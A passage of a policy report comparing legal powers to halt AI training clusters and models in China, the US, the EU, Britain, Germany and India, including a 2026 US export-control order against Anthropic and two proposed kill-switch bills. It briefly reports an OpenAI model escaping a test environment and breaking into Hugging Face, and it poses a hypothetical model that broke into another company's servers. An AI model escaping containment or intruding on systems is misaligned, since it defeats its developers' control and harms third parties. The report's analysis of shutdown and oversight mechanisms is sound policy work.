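The state owes compensation for unlawful actions and for some lawful ones, such as withdrawing a valid licence in the public interest or requisitioning equipment in an emergency. A company lawfully punished for its own breach receives no compensation.

If a suspension is unlawful, the State Compensation Law covers necessary running costs during the closure, such as rent and wages, but generally not lost profits. An operator renting out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $480,000 in revenue a day and recover only part of it. Compensation is therefore unlikely to deter a ministry from ordering a shutdown.

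A reconsideration body can also find an order unlawful but leave it in force if annulling it would seriously harm the national or public interest. An operator of AI chips could therefore win the legal argument and still not be allowed to restart.

### How often challenges succeed

Chinese agencies sometimes lose administrative reconsideration cases. Tang Yijun, then justice minister, told the legislature in 2022 that reconsideration bodies had completed 2.444 million cases by the end of 2021 and corrected about 350,000 unlawful or improper acts, a correction rate of 14.3 percent. They corrected another 39,000 in the first nine months of 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese administrative reconsideration organs rectify 39,000 cases in first 9 months* (2025).

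Courts have become easier to use since the litigation law was amended in 2014. The amendments responded to complaints that people had trouble filing suits, getting proper judgments and having them enforced, as He Haibo explains in *How Much Progress Can Legislation Bring?*. The number of cases that courts accepted rose sharply afterwards. Most estimates of plaintiffs' success rate were below 10 percent just before the amendments and have since been between 10 and 20 percent. These estimates leave out some practical victories, in which an agency changes its decision and persuades the plaintiff to withdraw.

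These figures are weak evidence of how courts would treat a halt order. They cover all kinds of disputes, many with local governments over matters such as land or work injuries, and people with hopeless cases may never file. Overruling a county land office is also much less politically risky for a judge than allowing the restart of an AI cluster that the State Council considers dangerous.

There is no well-known case of a large data-center or cloud operator suing MIIT over a suspension. Customers have sometimes sued operators instead. In 2007 the economist Hu Xingdou won a refund from a Beijing web-hosting company that had closed his site over allegedly illegal content. A similar claim might lead an operator to ask officials for a written order before cutting off a customer, but it would not restart the customer's training run.

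### The Party and the courts

The litigation law protects judges from interference by administrative agencies, social organisations and individuals. It does not list the Communist Party, whose political-legal commissions oversee courts, prosecutors and police. Party bodies also vet senior judges. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

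Courts operate under Party leadership, but officials do not dictate every verdict. The central leadership has reasons to let courts correct local governments, since lawsuits reveal abuses and give people an alternative to protest. The litigation law lets higher courts move cases out of the area where the dispute arose, which reduces local officials' influence. Moving a case offers little protection when the order comes from the central leadership, because the new court answers to it too.

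Large companies also have practical reasons not to sue. A cloud provider needs MIIT's goodwill for its next licence renewal and may need other ministries' approval for data exports or a share sale. It could lose more by winning a lawsuit than by leaving its chips idle for a month. Alibaba gave up its right to a hearing in its antitrust case, and none of the main targets of the 2020–2022 crackdown publicly fought its regulator in court.

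### Checks inside the state

Other officials may resist a shutdown order more effectively. In November 2009 China's press regulator ordered the games company NetEase to stop charging for World of Warcraft and stop registering new players. The culture ministry publicly accused the regulator of exceeding its authority, and the game stayed online. At least as many authorities are involved in AI compute, so if MIIT issued an order alone, the NDRC could object because it wants the data centers built, or a province could object because it has invested in them.

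Investors can also influence policy. In December 2023 the press regulator published draft limits on spending in online games, and shares in Tencent and NetEase fell sharply the same day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month. Officials considering a long, industry-wide halt would expect share prices to fall much further.

These checks work best before the top leadership has committed itself. A ministry can object while officials are drafting an order, and a province can ask for exemptions afterwards. Neither is likely to defy a clear instruction from Xi Jinping in the first days of an emergency. The checks would mainly delay the decision, narrow the order or end it sooner.

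### Which steps an agency could skip

Chinese legal scholarship holds that the law still applies in an emergency. In *紧急状态与行政法治* (2004), the judge and scholar Jiang Bixin argued that emergency powers are necessary but that the law must regulate their use. The table compares what the statutes allow with what officials could probably do without being punished.

| Step | Could an agency lawfully skip it in an emergency? | Could it skip it in fact? |
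|---|---|---|
| Approval from the agency's head before a compulsory measure | Yes, but it must get approval within 24 hours | Yes |
| Waiting until daytime or the end of a holiday | Yes | Yes |
| Notice and a hearing | Not for a penalty; an emergency ban on using equipment does not require a hearing | Yes, by calling the order temporary or persuading the company to waive its rights |
| Waiting six months before asking a court to enforce a penalty | Yes, if public security requires immediate enforcement | Yes, if a carrier or grid company acts instead |
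| A legal basis for the order | No | Often, if the company obeys an informal request |
| Announcing the emergency measures | No | Probably, if the order affects only a few companies |
| Suspending the order during a challenge | Yes, this is already the normal rule | Yes |
| Later review by a court or ministry | No, unless the order is outside their jurisdiction | Usually, because large companies rarely sue |
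| Compensation for requisitioned equipment | No, but payment can come later | It could delay payment or offer too little |

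## Shutdown orders in democracies compared

Judges in democracies are more willing than Chinese judges to block government action. A government that wants to shut down AI chips first needs a law that covers them, and the United States, the European Union, Britain and India have none written for that purpose. Their officials would have to use older powers over trade, telecommunications and emergencies, or newer rules on AI products.

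| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it reaches | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | President | Property and deals in which a foreigner has an interest | Federal courts |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war, for wired networks | President | Facilities for wire communication | Federal courts; owners get compensation |
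| US Defense Production Act | The needs of national defense | President, usually through an agency | Orders for goods, services and facilities | Federal courts |
| US export controls | A national security concern | Commerce Department | Exports, and foreigners' access to technology | Very limited |
| EU AI Act, models | A breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | EU courts |
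| EU AI Act, systems | A risk to health, safety or basic rights | National market authorities | AI systems on the EU market | National courts |
| British Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Ministers | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could cover | Parliament within seven days; courts |
| Indian suspension rules | A public emergency or threat to public safety | National or state home secretary | Telecom services in an area | Committee within five days; courts |

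Britain's shutdown power is the only one in the table broad enough to cover any AI cluster, whoever owns it and whatever it is computing. Most of the others would not cover a company that trains an unreleased model on its own chips in its own country.

### American emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, the government can forbid the use of property in which a foreign person has an interest. If ByteDance rented a cluster in Virginia, the president could forbid the cluster's American owner from providing it. To stop an American company from training a model on its own chips, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the project, such as a foreign customer or lender.

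The act works best against foreign suppliers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used it to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Kaspersky had to stop new sales after a month and software updates after about 100 days, which gave customers time to switch.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a kill switch, because it lets the U.S. president close any facility for wire communication, or put it under government control, during a war or threat of war. The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment that supports the sending of messages, so the government could argue that a data center qualifies. That argument is weak for a cluster that carries no messages for anyone. No president has used the section against the internet.

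The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government require companies to fill its orders before those of private customers. The Pentagon could use it to order computing from a cloud company. An AI developer might then lose the use of its 10,000 chips, but the chips would keep running, much as they would under China's mobilization law. The act also protects a company that obeys from damages claims by the customers it displaces, so a cloud provider would have less reason to hesitate.

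American courts have stopped a president who took over private industry without a law authorizing it. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A judge ruled for the owners three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the Supreme Court did not rule for the owners until 2 June. Because almost eight weeks passed between the order and the final decision, an AI company with an equally strong case could win in court and still lose a training run of that length.

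### The WeChat and TikTok injunctions of 2020

Judges moved faster in 2020, after President Trump signed orders that August against ByteDance's TikTok and Tencent's messaging app WeChat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 18 September, the Commerce Department issued detailed rules that would have barred app stores from offering the apps and American companies from hosting them or carrying their traffic. The hosting and traffic bans would have started later for TikTok.

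A group of WeChat users sued, but Tencent did not. Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on 19 September, a day before it was due to start. She found that the ban raised serious questions about free speech, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. She also thought the government had milder options, such as keeping WeChat off official devices.

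TikTok sued in Washington, and nine days later Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. He found that the government had probably exceeded its authority under the act, which exempts personal communications and the exchange of information. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the ban on hosting in a case brought by three TikTok video creators. President Biden withdrew both of Trump's orders in June 2021.

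Neither U.S. ban took effect. Didi, by contrast, never publicly challenged its removal from Chinese app stores. India is also a democracy, but its June 2020 ban on TikTok, WeChat and 57 other Chinese apps took effect, and no court restored them.

The injunctions offer less protection to AI clusters than to apps. Users won two of the three cases by pointing to speech that the bans would have cut off, but a model in training has no users yet. Its developer could argue that making a model is a form of expression, but that argument would be harder to win.

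The judges in the TikTok cases also objected to the law the president had used. In April 2024, Congress passed a new law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. A halt order based on a clear statute would similarly be much harder to block than one that stretches the meaning of an old law.

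### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The American government has already forced a leading AI company to take models offline within an evening. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

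Anthropic removed the models for everyone, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic did not try to separate customers by nationality. Doing so would have been especially hard where other companies had built the models into their own software. Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, Gizmodo reported.

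Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the order. Both accounts are self-interested, and the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

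#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Two features of export law made the order possible. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as Lawfare explains.

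The US Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The two provisions that the letter cited fit the order poorly. One covers military-intelligence uses by customers from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to all foreigners, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog described as odd. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which is closer to the government's stated concern. According to the essay, Anthropic might have been able to avoid the order because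 the export rules exempt some software that is already widely available.

#### How it ended

Anthropic does not appear to have tested these arguments in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general law on judicial review of agencies, so the company could not have relied on that law as TikTok did. It could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers.

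The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department had completed a review of the security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The outage lasted twice as long as TikTok's wait for its first injunction.

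Other parts of government had little influence over the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). But he had to answer questions about it in public five weeks later, whereas MIIT never officially explained its suspension of Alibaba Cloud.

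The order is good evidence that the US government can act as fast as China's when one company controls access to a model. The CAC's first order to Didi was as quick but only blocked new customers, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing users.

We can learn much less from the order about stopping chips. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the company could have used the same machines to run those. The letter also didn't forbid its American employees from training new models. Like Didi, the company wanted the restriction lifted, so it had a strong reason to cooperate.

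### The two bills of July 2026

Anthropic's statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set by statute. On 23 July members of both parties introduced two House bills that would each create such a power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, criticized Commerce for "awkwardly" using an export law in June. It also cited an OpenAI model that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

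The table compares the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | A serious incident has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
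| What it can stop | A model's operation and users' access to it | Development, release and internal use |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, with renewals |
| First appeal | Petition within 48 hours; answer within five days | Request for a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, generally after a final order |
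| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Under either bill, as under Chinese law, an appeal would not automatically suspend an order. The FRONTIER Act would also bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer claims that the Act itself is unconstitutional. Chinese law is less strict on this point, because an operator can sue immediately, though it has little chance of winning.

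The FRONTIER Act compensates with deadlines and a duty to give reasons. The secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove at the hearing that it is adequate. A provisional order expires within 45 days, and the secretary cannot simply issue another on the same facts. A final order needs written findings, and each renewal needs new ones. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days.

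#### What the bills would miss

The Kill Switch Act has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that the company offers to others. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that exempts a new model in its first year, because it had no revenue the year before, so Fable 5 might not have been covered in June.

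The bill's list of incidents also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the breach, although its sponsors cite it as a reason for the legislation.

The FRONTIER Act is much closer to a halt order for AI training. It applies to any company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, including helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control.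 Officials could act before any harm occurred because the danger only has to be foreseeable.

An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer violate it. A cloud provider that kept running a forbidden training job would be at risk, and a landlord that kept supplying power might be too. But if everyone refused to comply, the secretary would still need a court's help, because the bill doesn't let officials switch off the machines themselves.

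One clause of the FRONTIER Act would limit the executive more than current law does. It would make the Act the only law that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used another law for that reason, the developer could sue and the order would be unenforceable. The Commerce Department could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage, so the clause might not prevent another letter like the one in June.

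#### Status

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's main sponsor, wanted a vote before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November and will hold the majority next year, so he will be better placed to promote a new version.

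A dispute about state laws could delay the FRONTIER Act. The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reported that a November summary from Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection, but that she had not released a new text.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator John Kennedy was planning a separate bill in September to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, and that members of both parties expected no AI bill to pass soon. Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". According to Zhang, leaders in Beijing also wait for a crisis before acting.

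### The European Union and its members

The EU's AI Act treats AI mainly as a product. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

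National authorities have a similar power over finished AI systems. If a system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they can order the supplier to correct it or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. If the supplier does nothing, they can ban the system in their own country and notify the European Commission and the other member states, any of which can object within three months.

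Neither power would shut down a data center, so a company that withdrew a model from the EU could keep running it for customers in Brazil or use the same chips to train its successor. The act also exempts military and national security uses, along with most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision remains in force while the case is pending, but the court's president can suspend it if the developer has a serious argument and would otherwise suffer severe and lasting harm. In urgent cases, the president can suspend it before hearing from the Commission.

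EU member states mostly handle emergencies under their own laws, which vary widely. The best recent example is from France, where the government blocked TikTok in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia for two weeks during riots in May 2024. France's highest administrative court refused to lift the block while it was in force. In April 2025, almost a year after the block ended, the same court ruled that it had been unlawful because the government had set no time limit and had not first looked for a milder measure.

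Germany gives companies unusually strong protection against ordinary orders. A formal objection normally suspends the order, the reverse of the rule in China. Urgent police measures are an exception, and other authorities can demand immediate compliance if they explain in writing why the public interest requires it, though a court can then restore the suspension. An official trying to stop a dangerous cluster would certainly use one of these exceptions, but a judge could review that choice within days or even hours.

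### Britain and India

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. They can act before the event happens if it is about to occur. The regulations can ban an activity or take over property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore ban all AI training on clusters above a certain size.

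Ministers can make regulations under the act only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate, and the measures are in proportion to the danger. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Stopping an eight-week training run for its full planned length would therefore take at least two sets of regulations. Courts can also strike down regulations that violate human rights.

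Britain did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how a court would apply them to a computer. The government might also struggle to show that existing laws were inadequate if the operator was willing to stop voluntarily.

India often uses its emergency powers to shut down the internet. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns there in 2024, one fewer than in Myanmar, which was under military rule. Under rules issued that year, a national or state home secretary can suspend telecom services in an area for up to 15 days at a time. In urgent cases a less senior official can give the order, but the home secretary must confirm it within 24 hours. The government must publish the order with its reasons, and a committee of senior officials reviews it within five days.

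The longest shutdown shows how little these checks can achieve. In August 2019 India's government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that a shutdown must be necessary, proportionate and limited in time, and that the government must publish its orders. But the judges did not restore the connection themselves, and fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021, after 18 months, compared with just over ten months for China's shutdown in Xinjiang.

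India's experience weakens the claim that democracies cannot cut networks quickly or for long. But India's suspension rules cover only telecom services, so this experience does not show that India could halt AI training.

### One data center in three places

A single example makes the differences easier to see. A private company owns a 100-megawatt data center and leases it to an AI firm, which owns the chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, there are about 67,000 of them, and they would rent for some $3.2 million a day at $2 an hour. The comparison assumes that:

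- the AI firm is locally owned and is training a model it has not released
- during a test, the model broke into another company's servers, but the firm says it has fixed the problem and wants to continue
- the site has its own substation, and generators with 12 hours of fuel
- the clock starts when someone signs the order, so the times leave out discovering the danger and preparing the paperwork

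The times are estimates.

| Place | Who signs | Basis | Who acts on site | Shortest plausible time | Can a court pause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | The government's emergency command | Emergency ban on using equipment, assuming officials call the breach an accident | The firm's engineers; if they refuse, the landlord or grid company | 1 hour if the firm obeys; up to a day if it refuses | In law, yes; in practice, very unlikely |
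| Virginia, current law | A federal judge, at the FBI's request | Warrant to seize machines, assuming the judge accepts that they are linked to a crime | FBI agents, with the landlord's help | Half a day | Yes, and a judge must approve it first |
| Virginia, under the FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Provisional order, assuming the breach shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The firm's engineers; if they refuse, a court enforces the order | 1 to 2 hours if the firm obeys; a day or more if it refuses | For up to 45 days, only on constitutional grounds |
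| Germany | A state police commander | General police power to avert danger, assuming another breach is likely | The firm's engineers; if they refuse, police and the landlord | 2 hours if the firm obeys; half a day if it refuses | Yes, possibly the same day |

In Inner Mongolia, officials could approach the firm, the landlord and the grid company at the same time. The landlord may have no data-center licence to lose, but the emergency law still applies to it. The estimate of up to a day allows for the time the generators could run on their fuel, and the landlord could shorten that time by switching off the racks.

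Under current law, a shutdown is hardest to order in Virginia. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, but the FBI needs evidence of a crime, and American hacking law punishes people who break in intentionally. It is unclear whose intention counts when a model acts against its developer's wishes. Agents could not easily remove 67,000 chips, so they would probably shut the machines down and seal the rooms. The firm could then ask the court to return its property.

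Commerce could instead send the firm an export-control letter, perhaps with another 90-minute deadline. The letter would bar the firm's foreign engineers from the model, which might slow the work badly, but American engineers could continue the run. Virginia's governor can also declare a state of emergency and issue orders with the force of law. Nobody has tried that against an AI company, and a court would probably hear the firm's objections within days.

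An American landlord would also be slow to help officials without a formal order. If it switched off the racks after a phone call from an official, the firm renting them could sue it for breaking the lease and ask a judge to restore the power. The losses would exceed $3 million a day, so the landlord's lawyers would insist on a court order.

Germany's 16 states control the police, so the federal government would normally have to ask the state concerned, much as Beijing would have to work through Inner Mongolia. The breach gives the police a strong case, because they may act to prevent crimes and protect other people's property. The firm could go to the local administrative court the same day, and a judge could let it restart the chips while the court studied the evidence. The police would therefore need technical evidence that the model was likely to break out again.

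The three places differ more if the model has not yet done anything and officials only fear what it will be able to do. China's emergency law fits this case poorly, but an official could telephone the firm, which would probably comply. In Virginia there would be no crime and so no warrant. German police need facts showing that harm is likely soon, and a prediction about a half-trained model might not be enough.

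The FRONTIER Act would change the American answer most in that situation, because it covers impending risks and unreleased models. The 67,000 chips would take about six weeks to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if each ran at 40 percent of the speed of an Nvidia H100. But officials would not have to wait that long, because the bill covers a company as soon as it starts training such a model. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because the firm has neither released the model nor earned money from it.

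Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an order would cost the firm up to $10 million a day, three times what the chips could earn in that time. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is less than half a day's earnings from the chips. A Chinese firm would have more to fear from losing its electricity or other permits, or from having its managers detained.
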